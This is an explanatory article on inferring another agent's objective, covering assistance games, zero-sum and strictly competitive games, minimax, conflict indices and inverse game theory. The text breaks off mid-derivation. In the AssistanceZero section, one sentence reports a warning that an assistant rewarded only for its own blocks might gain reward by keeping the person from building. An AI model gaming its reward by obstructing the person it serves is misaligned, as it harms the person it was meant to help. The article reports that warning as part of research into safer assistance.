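# Inferring and assisting another agent's objective when interests are opposed

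## Reward inference and assistance games

Reward inference means estimating an agent's objective from its behaviour. In assistance, a machine estimates a person's objective and then acts to achieve it. Artificial intelligence researchers developed both with cases in mind where the person gains when the machine understands her. But many agents lose when others understand them. A poker player loses money when her opponents read her correctly, and a network intruder loses access. Studying reward inference and assistance when one side's gain is the other side's loss draws on both game theory and machine learning.

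### Games and beliefs

An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. Its payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves its objective. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, this number is called the reward. A strategy (or policy) is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might face, and it may include random choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and payoff functions that rate every combination of strategies for each player.

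The standard model for interactions that run over time is the Markov game. The game has a state, and in each round the players choose actions. The current state and actions determine the players' rewards and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if two rounds later, so a reward of 1 in every round forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

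A player who lacks some fact has a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possibility. Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Write $\theta$ for a guess about another agent's objective, $b(\theta)$ for the probability of that guess beforehand, and $a$ for an action the agent then takes. The new probability is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

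Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that guests who want tea reach for the kettle 80% of the time and those who want coffee 40%. If the guest reaches for the kettle, the probability that they want tea rises from 1/2 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3. Evidence favours the hypothesis under which it is more probable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) presents as the subject's central insight.

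### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent was doing well by that function. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

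Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any record, since under it no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell first characterised the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, then used a heuristic to choose the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later versions of IRL allow for mistakes, usually by assuming that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))$, where $Q$ is the long-run reward that follows from the action if $\theta$ is the true objective. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and at high $\beta$ it almost always takes a best action. Combining this model with Bayes' rule makes every action evidence about $\theta$.

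Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL also assumes a passive learner and an expert that pursues its own interest, unaware that anyone will learn from the record. For example, someone making coffee who makes it the same way whether or not a camera is running does nothing to inform or mislead the observer.

### The assistance game

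*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to build a helpful machine, with a coffee drinker as its example. The first is that a robot that adopted her reward function would want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of increasing her reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second, harder flaw is that efficient behaviour makes poor instruction. A person who knows that the robot is learning would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, but IRL does not model such teaching.

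Their replacement, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), now more often goes by the name of assistance game. It is a Markov game between a person, H, and an assistant, R (for robot):

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions open to the two players. $T$ gives the probability of each next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible objectives, and only the person observes the true one, $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. $P_0$ is the distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

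Because the players always agree on which outcome is better, we can look for the best *pair* of policies, as though the two had chosen a plan together before the person learned $\theta$. Finding this pair is equivalent to solving a planning problem for an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a one-agent planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the hidden part has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ possible values, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$. General team problems, where every member has a private history, are exponentially harder to solve.

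The planning problem is still hard because the coordinator chooses among rules that assign the person an action for each possible objective. With ten actions and twenty objectives, there are $10^{20}$ such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor. Because the person has full information, its algorithm can compute her best reply to a plan directly instead of searching through all her rules.

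### Why the person teaches

The shared reward has no term for teaching, so the incentive to teach comes from what the assistant does afterwards. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quantifies this incentive. A person values paperclips at $\theta$ each and staples at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot, which is far more productive, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and working alone she would make two, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that she likes staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $92 \times 0.51 = 46.92$. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. In equilibrium she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92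 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert working as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The same paper tests the effect in simulation on a grid with rewarding and unrewarding regions. An expert demonstration heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. An instructive demonstration also visits the other good regions. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot made better estimates and performed better after instructive demonstrations. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment supports the reasoning about the incentive more than any claim about how people behave.

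A learner that does not expect instruction can also get stuck on the wrong objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building robot and two target shapes. From a half-built stack, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs a block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a prior probability of 0.3, and the person puts a block at the side. An ideal expert would always make that move for the first shape and would make it half the time for the second, so Bayes' rule gives the first shape a probability of $0.3/(0.3 + 0.35)$, about 0.46, and the robot builds the second. If the prior for the first shape is below 1/3, no move by the person can prevent this, however rational the robot assumes she is.

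A robot that expects to be taught avoids this problem. Someone who wanted the second shape would do best to put the block on top, which removes all doubt, so the robot can take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first. The literature calls such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games in which one round of this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step and gives an optimal pair of strategies. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the word "cooperative" in CIRL to the person's incentive to be informative, which exists because an informed robot is more helpful.

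### A game small enough to solve by hand

The following game has two states and two actions for each player. The payoffs come from the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, and are used in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019). In Aumann and Maschler's version, one player pays the other, but here both players receive the number shown.

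| | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin flip sets the state before the first round, and the state never changes. The row player chooses top or bottom, the column player chooses left or right, and only the row player sees the result of the flip. They move simultaneously in every round, then see each other's moves.

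Row does best to play truthfully: top in state 1, bottom in state 2. In the first round column has nothing to go on, and either guess is right half the time, for an expected payoff of 1/2. Then column sees row's move. Truthful play makes top certain in state 1 and impossible in state 2, so a single top takes column's belief in state 1 from 1/2 to 1. From the second round on column matches the state and both players earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 the total is

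$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 0.5 + 9 = 9.5$$

No plan can do better, because column must make its first move without knowing how the coin landed. The total would have been 10 if column had known the state from the start, and 5 if column had ignored row's moves throughout. Observing one action therefore recovers 4.5 of the 5 points that column's ignorance would lose. Unlike the maker of paperclips, row gives up nothing to provide this information.

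### Larger assistance games

For years researchers could solve assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a building task in the video game Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house, but only the person sees the plan. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed.

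PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed on this task. An assistant that does not yet know the goal mostly places blocks wrongly, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. The best tuned variant built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, uses those predictions to plan. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

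These results are good, but they depend on the fixed model of the person to which AssistanceZero fits the assistant, a limitation that bears on reward inference generally. Models that assumed near-optimal pursuit of reward were poor. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of a house, while a simulated person trained purely to maximise reward had finished 79%. The best model combined imitation of human players with planning. The shared reward also mattered. When Laidlaw and colleagues experimented with rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, they warned that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain reward by keeping the person from building.

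In July 2026, after working systems had already been built, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In its version of the game, the person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant moves after seeing her action. (In the two-state game, that would let column earn 1 from the first round.) The measure of failure is "assistance regret", which is a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus what the players earned. For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%, regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round against that 63% benchmark shrinks towards zero. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which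 sequences of her actions signal a new policy, the bound improves to about $\sqrt{T}$.

The proof treats the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each thing the person might do. She picks the best item for her current preference, so each new item adds less value as the menu grows. This property is called submodularity, and good approximation methods exist for problems that have it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn when an adversary picks each preference in response to earlier play.

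Even that adversary controls only the preferences, and the person and the assistant still receive the same reward. Zhang and colleagues keep nearly the same tuple, but the player who knows $\theta$ receives $R$ and the player who has to guess $\theta$ receives $-R$. How do these opposite payoffs affect inference and assistance?

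## What it means for interests to be opposed

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add to zero in every outcome, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Zhang and colleagues' game is zero-sum, and so is the much smaller game below. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player receives the negative of each number.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

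### When the payoffs do not add to zero

Payoffs have no natural unit or zero. An agent that maximises its expected payoff makes the same choices if we multiply all its payoffs by a positive number or add a constant to them. Suppose we add 5 to each of row's payoffs in the table, and triple column's and then add 10. The four cells become (7, 4), (4, 13), (4, 13) and (6, 7), with row's payoff first. Both players now receive a positive payoff in every outcome and the totals vary from 11 to 17, but the conflict is unchanged. If we plot the four outcomes on a graph, they lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and they still do after any rescaling of this kind. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* proposes this line as a better description of such games than the sum.

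Game theorists call a game strictly competitive if every change of strategies that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's. Every zero-sum game has this property, but researchers disagreed for decades about whether any games do besides zero-sum games and rescaled versions of them. Robert Aumann asserted in 1987 that none do, while others treated strictly competitive games as a wider class. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) found no earlier proof of Aumann's claim and gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. They showed that in any strictly competitive game with finitely many actions, the column player's payoff is always $-\lambda$ times the row player's payoff plus a constant, for some $\lambda > 0$.

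One proof starts by rescaling the numbers so that row's payoff and column's loss both run from 0 to 1. Column's loss must be 1 in exactly the cells where row's payoff is 1, since otherwise some change of cell would hurt column without helping row. The same holds for the cells with 0. Suppose the two tables differ somewhere, and take the cell where they differ most. By mixing between a cell with 0 and a cell with 1, the players can give row the same expected payoff as in that cell. Strict competition then requires column's expected loss to match that cell too, so the average difference over the mixture must equal the largest difference. But the mixture puts some weight on a cell where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller than the largest difference. This contradiction shows that the rescaled tables are identical.

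The theorem requires the condition to hold even when players randomise. Suppose a game has payoffs (3, 0) for top-left, (1, 1) for top-right and bottom-left, and (0, 3) for bottom-right. The row and column players rank these outcomes in opposite order. But if each tosses a coin to choose an action, each expects 1.25, so both prefer this to a certain (1, 1). Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that opposed rankings of individual outcomes do not always stay opposed under randomisation, and Aumann's wording leaves this out. They also extend the theorem beyond finite sets of actions, to any game in which players can mix their strategies and both payoffs are linear in each player's mixture when the other's is held fixed.

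*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) also points out that when two players' payoffs are not perfectly negatively correlated, a side payment, meaning an action that lowers one player's own payoff but benefits the other, can create a common interest where there was none. So opposed rankings of outcomes are weaker evidence of pure conflict than they seem.

### The minimax theorem

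In the game at the start, row can guarantee no more than −1 with a fixed action. Row loses 1 if it always plays top and column answers with right, or if it always plays bottom and column answers with left. Column can keep row's payoff to at most 1 by always playing right, but no fixed action can keep it any lower.

Randomising closes the gap. Let row play top with probability $p$. Its expected payoff is

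$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1 \ \text{ against left,} \qquad -p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p \ \text{ against right.}$$

Raising $p$ increases row's expected payoff against left and reduces it against right, so the smaller of the two payoffs is greatest where they are equal, at $p = 2/5$, where both are $1/5$. This is row's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation has column play left with probability $2/5$, which holds row to $1/5$ whatever row does. Since row can guarantee $1/5$ and column can prevent row from getting more, the value of the game is $1/5$.

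That the two figures meet is no accident of this table. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), John von Neumann (1928) proved that they meet in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write $A$ for row's table of payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ for the two players' mixtures, so that $x^\top A y$ is row's expected payoff. The minimax theorem states that

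$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y$$

The left side is what row gets if it must announce its mixture first and column replies. On the right, column announces first. Going second can never be a disadvantage, so the left side is at most the right side in any case. The theorem's content is that they are equal, which means that a player who mixes correctly loses nothing when the other side learns the odds. (Learning the actual move in advance is another matter.)

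For larger tables we can find the mixtures by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Row looks for the largest number $v$ and probabilities $x_i$ that add to 1, such that

$$\sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge v \quad \text{for every column action } j$$

In the small game the constraints are $3p - 1 \ge v$ and $1 - 2p \ge v$. Column's problem has the same form with the inequalities reversed, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, both solutions give the same $v$. Both problems can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the table. No polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games generally. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own.

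In a zero-sum game, a pair of maximin strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is such a pair. Equilibria are therefore interchangeable: if $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are equilibria, so is $(x, y')$. Strategy $x$ guarantees row at least the value of the game, and $y'$ holds row to at most the value, so $(x, y')$ gives exactly the value and neither player can do better by deviating. Row can therefore play its half of any equilibrium without knowing which one column has chosen. This can fail in games that are not zero-sum. When two drivers meet on a country lane, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

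The guarantee applies to row's average payoff over many plays, and it holds against any opponent, whether an expert, a beginner, or someone with other aims. With $p = 2/5$, row also averages no more than the guaranteed 1/5 a round, even against a column player who always chooses left. Against that player, row could earn 2 a round by always playing top.

### What is left to infer

Row's calculation never used column's payoffs. A row player who knows nothing about column can still play top two-fifths of the time and average at least 1/5. If row knows that the game is zero-sum, it already knows column's objective, which is row's own payoff table with the signs reversed, up to an unknown scale $\lambda$ that doesn't affect column's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning could at best recover what row knew before the first move. In the two-state game of common interest, by contrast, a column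 player who ignored row's moves lost nearly half of what the pair could earn. An outside observer who knows neither table has a harder task than row, and has to work from the moves alone.

So in a zero-sum game with known payoffs, there is nothing to infer about the other side's objective. Players rarely understand real opponents this well, and the knowledge this argument depends on can be missing in three ways.

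A player may know that the game is zero-sum without knowing which zero-sum game it is. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give an example with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport and a beach. Take the version in which the vendors care only about beating each other, so that each one's payoff is half the amount by which her profit exceeds her rival's. The weather is sunny or cloudy with equal probability, and only the first vendor knows which. Her payoffs are:

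| | Sunny, rival at airport | Sunny, rival at beach | Cloudy, rival at airport | Cloudy, rival at beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | −10 | −180 | −10 | 20 |
| Beach | 60 | −50 | −40 | 0 |

Wherever her rival goes, she does better at the beach in sunshine and at the airport under cloud. If her rival picks the airport she averages 25, and if he picks the beach she averages −15, so he picks the beach. Had he known the weather, he would have joined her in either case and she would have averaged −30, so his ignorance lowers his average payoff by 15. Knowing that her payoffs are the negative of his does not help him, because he does not know his own. The learner in the game of Zhang and colleagues is in the same position, since $\theta$ enters both players' rewards.

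Or a player may know its own payoffs but not whether the game is zero-sum at all. Suppose that row, in the small game, thinks that column is a friend with probability $c$. A friend has the same payoffs as row and plays left, hoping for the outcome worth 2 to each. An enemy has the opposite payoffs and, expecting top, plays right. If row always plays top, it expects

$$2c - (1 - c) = 3c - 1$$

which beats the guaranteed 1/5 as soon as $c$ is above 2/5. At $c = 1/2$ row earns 0.5 a round this way. If someone told row before each round whether it faced the friend or the enemy, it could play top against the friend and its maximin mixture against the enemy, for an average of 1.1. The information is worth 0.6 a round, a good deal more than the whole value of the zero-sum game, and column's past moves are now worth studying. (An enemy would of course like to pass for the friend.)

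Finally, a player may be sure that the opponent is hostile but not know what it values most. Suppose a company can guard only one of its two servers at a time, and an intruder gets in only if he attacks the other. The company would lose 3 if he got into the records server and 1 if he got into the payments server. By guarding records 75% of the time, it holds its expected loss to 0.75 whichever server he attacks. But suppose the intruder would gain only 1 from records and 3 from payments, and has learned from watching how often the company guards each server. If the company knew this, it could do better by guarding payments 70% of the time. The intruder would then expect to gain $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ from attacking payments and $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ from attacking records, so he would attack payments, and the company's expected loss would be $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$.

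If the company guessed wrong, and the intruder shared its valuation and wanted the records, the company would lose $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ under the 70% schedule. That is nearly three times the loss it could have guaranteed without guessing his priorities, so a guess about an opponent's priorities helps only if it is right.

The company can benefit from knowing the attacker's priorities because this game is not strictly competitive. The two sides disagree about whether there should be a breach, but if there is one, both would prefer that it be on the payments server.

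### Conflict by degrees

Kalai and Kalai separate what two players share from what they dispute. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two players' payoff tables. Then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

Every two-player game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Both players receive the average of their original payoffs in the common-interest game, while in the zero-sum game each receives half the difference between their own original payoff and the other player's.

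The game of Chicken shows how interests can be opposed. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves. Swerving alone is humiliating, and if neither swerves, they crash.

| Row's and column's actions | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Swerve, straight | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
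| Straight, swerve | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Straight, straight | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the shared part, a crash is worse than the other three outcomes, which are equally good. In the opposed part, going straight is better by 0.5 whatever the other driver does, so two drivers who cared only about beating each other would both go straight and crash.

Very little of the theory of zero-sum games carries over to Chicken. Chicken has one equilibrium in which only the row player swerves and another in which only the column player does. They are not interchangeable, because if each driver plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and crash. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin, and they crash a quarter of the time. The maximin strategy is to swerve, which guarantees at least 0.5. If both drivers swerve, they get 1 each, but either could do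 better by going straight, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

A driver in Chicken also needs to know the other driver's payoffs, which can't be inferred from their own. Suppose the column player values a crash at 0.6 instead of the 0 shown in the table. Going straight is then better for column whatever row does, so a row player who knows this should swerve and take 0.5.

Kalai and Kalai devised the split for an arbitrator proposing a fair deal to two players who can pay each other. The arbitrator tells them to play whatever is best in the shared part, then adjusts their equal shares by the value of the opposed part, which measures who would win if they fought. The best shared payoff and the value of the opposed part are both easy to compute. In a version of the hot-dog game without the weather, the best joint plan earns the vendors 240 in total, or 120 each, and the opposed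 part is worth 25 to the second vendor. The deal therefore gives the first vendor 95 and the second 145. The first vendor goes to the airport and the second to the beach, and the second then pays the first 55.

The same split provides a measure of how much of a game is conflict. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, first subtract each player's average payoff, because a fixed gift or fine changes nobody's incentives. Writing $a$ and $b$ for what remains in each cell, the index for two players is

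$$\frac{\sum (a - b)^2}{2 \sum (a^2 + b^2)}$$

with the sums taken over all cells. A game of pure common interest scores 0 and a zero-sum game scores 1. In Chicken both averages are 0.75, the numerator comes to 2 and the denominator to 5, so Chicken scores 0.4.

Without an arbitrator or side payments, this index matters a great deal. The hot-dog game scores 0.514, and Demuynck and colleagues construct two other games in which the arbitrator's deal is still 95 and 145. One scores 0, and its players should have no trouble agreeing on what to do. The other scores about 0.997 and is nearly pure conflict. Some evidence suggests that the index also tracks behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, people divided 20 units between fighting a rival and producing something jointly with that rival. When the experimenters made fighting more decisive in dividing the product, which raises the index from 0.236 to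 0.433, people fought more and earned less.

But both the deal and the index depend on adding one player's payoff to the other's, which only makes sense if the payoffs share a unit. Tripling column's payoffs in the small zero-sum game changes neither player's choices, and the game remains strictly competitive. Yet the shared part, which was zero, now equals the negative of row's own payoffs, as if row had an interest in losing, and the index drops from 1 to 0.8. Money can supply the common unit, so *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) limits its solution to players who can make binding agreements with side payments and who care only about the expected amount of money. Where there is no common unit, it is safer to check first whether some rescaling makes the payoffs cancel. If one does, there is no real common interest to look for.

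### A third player

Three players' payoffs can add to zero too, but the three cannot all be opposed to one another. If the first and third players each gain whenever the second loses, then they gain together. Suppose three people each put 2 dollars into a pot and then decide by majority vote how to divide it. Their net winnings add to zero however they divide it. But any two of them can vote to take 3 dollars each and leave the third with nothing, so every pair can gain by working together.

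For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues hold that games of pure conflict are almost entirely limited to two players, which is part of their case that such games are rare. They allow one exception, a many-player game that is really a set of separate two-player contests in which no outsider can interfere. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study networks that are also built from two-player games, where each pair of neighbours plays its own game and all the players' payoffs sum to zero. Linear programming still finds an equilibrium in these networks, but they lack other properties that make two-player zero-sum games simple. Different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, the strategies need not be interchangeable, and an equilibrium strategy need not be a maximin strategy.

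When there is a third player, a player can no longer infer its opponents' objectives from its own payoffs. Each of the three voters knows that the other two will together gain whatever she loses, but she doesn't know how they would divide it or which of them would be more willing to share it with her.

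## What competitive play reveals about payoffs

Inverse game theory estimates players' payoffs from a record of their play. Suppose an outside observer knows neither player's payoffs but has watched two opponents long enough to know the exact probability with which each chooses each action, and neither player cares who is watching. The main difficulty is identifiability, meaning whether even such perfect data on behaviour would single out one set of payoffs.

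### Why equilibrium play reveals little

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. They would do the same if they swapped roles, so an observer can't tell from their odds which one wants the match. The observer can't even tell that anything is at stake, because if nobody won or lost a penny, showing heads half the time would be as good as any other strategy.

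The same problem affects every zero-sum game in which both players mix over all their actions. A player at equilibrium mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff. In the notation of the minimax theorem, with $v$ for the value of the game, this means that

$$(Ay)_i = v \ \text{ for every row action } i, \qquad (x^\top A)_j = v \ \text{ for every column action } j$$

If we reverse the sign of every payoff, these equations still hold with $-v$ in place of $v$. They also hold if every payoff is zero. In each case neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the same pair of mixtures is an equilibrium of all three games.

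Take the small zero-sum game with payoffs of 2 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, where both players choose their first action two-fifths of the time. Every table with this equilibrium has the form

$$c + k\begin{pmatrix} 9 & -6 \\ -6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $c$ is a constant added to every cell. The true table has $c = k = 1/5$. From the players' odds, an observer can work out the numbers in the matrix but not the size or the sign of $k$. It therefore cannot tell whether row hopes for the top-left cell or dreads it.

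Actions that a player avoids are more informative. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) starts from a general version of these conditions, in which an unused action only has to be no better than the ones in use. If an unused action is strictly worse, reversing the payoffs would make it strictly better, so the reversed game no longer fits the observed play, although a game with all payoffs set to zero still does.

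In games that are not zero-sum, it is also easy to attribute one player's motives to the other. Let $b_{ij}$ be column's payoffs in a game with two actions each. If both players mix, row's probability $p$ of playing top must leave column indifferent between left and right:

$$p\,b_{11} + (1-p)\,b_{21} = p\,b_{12} + (1-p)\,b_{22}$$

Row's own payoffs do not appear in this equation, so row's behaviour depends on what column wants.

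The company in the earlier example can guard only one of its two servers, and would lose 3 from a breach of the records server and 1 from a breach of the payments server. If the company and the intruder choose at the same time, each knowing what the other stands to gain or lose, the intruder attacks records with the probability $r$ that leaves the company indifferent about which server to guard. This means $3r = 1 - r$, so he attacks records 25% of the time, whatever he would gain from either server. The company's behaviour does depend on his gains. It guards records 75% of the time if records are worth 3 to him and payments 1, and 25% of the time if those values are reversed.

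An analyst who applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the attacks would conclude that the intruder prefers payments, because he attacks them three times for every attack on records. The analyst would conclude this even if the intruder values records more. The evidence about his priorities is in the company's guard schedule.

### Early methods

Many reward functions fit the same play, so an observer needs other information to choose between them. Lin and colleagues use a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the observer holds before seeing any play. Their prior is Gaussian: its mean is the best initial guess at each reward, and its covariance describes how the rewards are related. The method discards every reward function under which the observed play would not be an equilibrium, then picks the most probable of the rest.

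Lin and colleagues tested this on simulated soccer between two players, A and B, on a grid of 20 squares. The player with the ball can carry it into the goal or shoot from anywhere, with a chance of scoring that depends on the square. The observer knew both players' complete strategies and had to infer where the goals were and how likely each shot was to score. A new player, C, then used the inferred rewards to compete against B in a version of the game where the ball passed between colliding players less often.

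The weak mean simply rewards a player for having the ball. The medium mean reflects a guess that the goals are somewhere along the two ends of the pitch, and the strong mean gives their exact squares. The weak covariance treats all rewards as unrelated. The strong covariance encodes the facts that a shot's chance of scoring depends only on where the shooter stands and that, in any given state, all moves other than shooting earn the same reward.

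| Mean | Covariance | Error in scoring chances | Decided games won by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.454 | 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 0.217 | 37.6% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.206 | 37.6% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Medium | Strong | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.026 | 49.2% |

The prior's covariance mattered more than its mean. An observer who knew how the rewards were related but had only a crude guess at their values did much better than one who knew exactly where the goals were but treated every reward as separate. C won 50% of decided games with the true rewards and played about as well with the strong covariance. With the weakest prior, it lost every decided game, while a player choosing moves at random won 23%. C probably did worse than random because a player who values possession for its own sake has no motive to shoot.

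When the ball rarely changed hands, players preferred to dribble up to the goal, so the observer also learned almost nothing about their chances of scoring from a distance. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) extended this work beyond zero-sum games, and its experiments again varied the mean and covariance of the prior.

Lin and colleagues assume that the players are exactly at equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, point out that hardly anyone would believe this of people playing Go or team sports. They assume only that the recorded experts play fairly well. For each candidate reward function, their method computes equilibrium strategies $f^*$ and $g^*$ for the two players and compares them with the experts' strategies $f^E$ and $g^E$:

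$$\text{gap} = v(f^*, g^E) - v(f^E, g^*)$$

Here $v$ is the first player's expected payoff. The gap measures how much an equilibrium player on either side would gain from the experts' mistakes. The algorithm alternates between finding equilibrium strategies with neural networks and adjusting the reward function to shrink the gap. An all-zero reward function would make the gap zero, so Wang and Klabjan add a penalty to exclude that solution. They report that the algorithm recovers both rewards and strategies well from imperfect play, in games too large for earlier methods.

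This measure detects only mistakes that an equilibrium player would profit from. In the small game, a maximin player averages the same payoff against every opponent, so the gap is zero however badly the experts play, and it stays zero if we reverse the payoffs. The method can detect more mistakes in large games, where many moves are plainly bad.

### Learning from noisy players

Mistakes can be more useful if we assume something about how players make them. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always. Each player responds in this noisy way to the other's actual, equally noisy, behaviour:

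$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta (Ay)_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta (Ay)_k}}, \qquad y_j = \frac{e^{-\beta (x^\top A)_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta (x^\top A)_k}}$$

As in the noisy version of inverse reinforcement learning, a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes, and as it grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Predicting play from payoffs is awkward here, because each player's odds appear in the other's exponent. Working backwards is easier, since the observer already knows $x$ and $y$. If we take logarithms and subtract the equation for each player's first action from the others, the denominators cancel:

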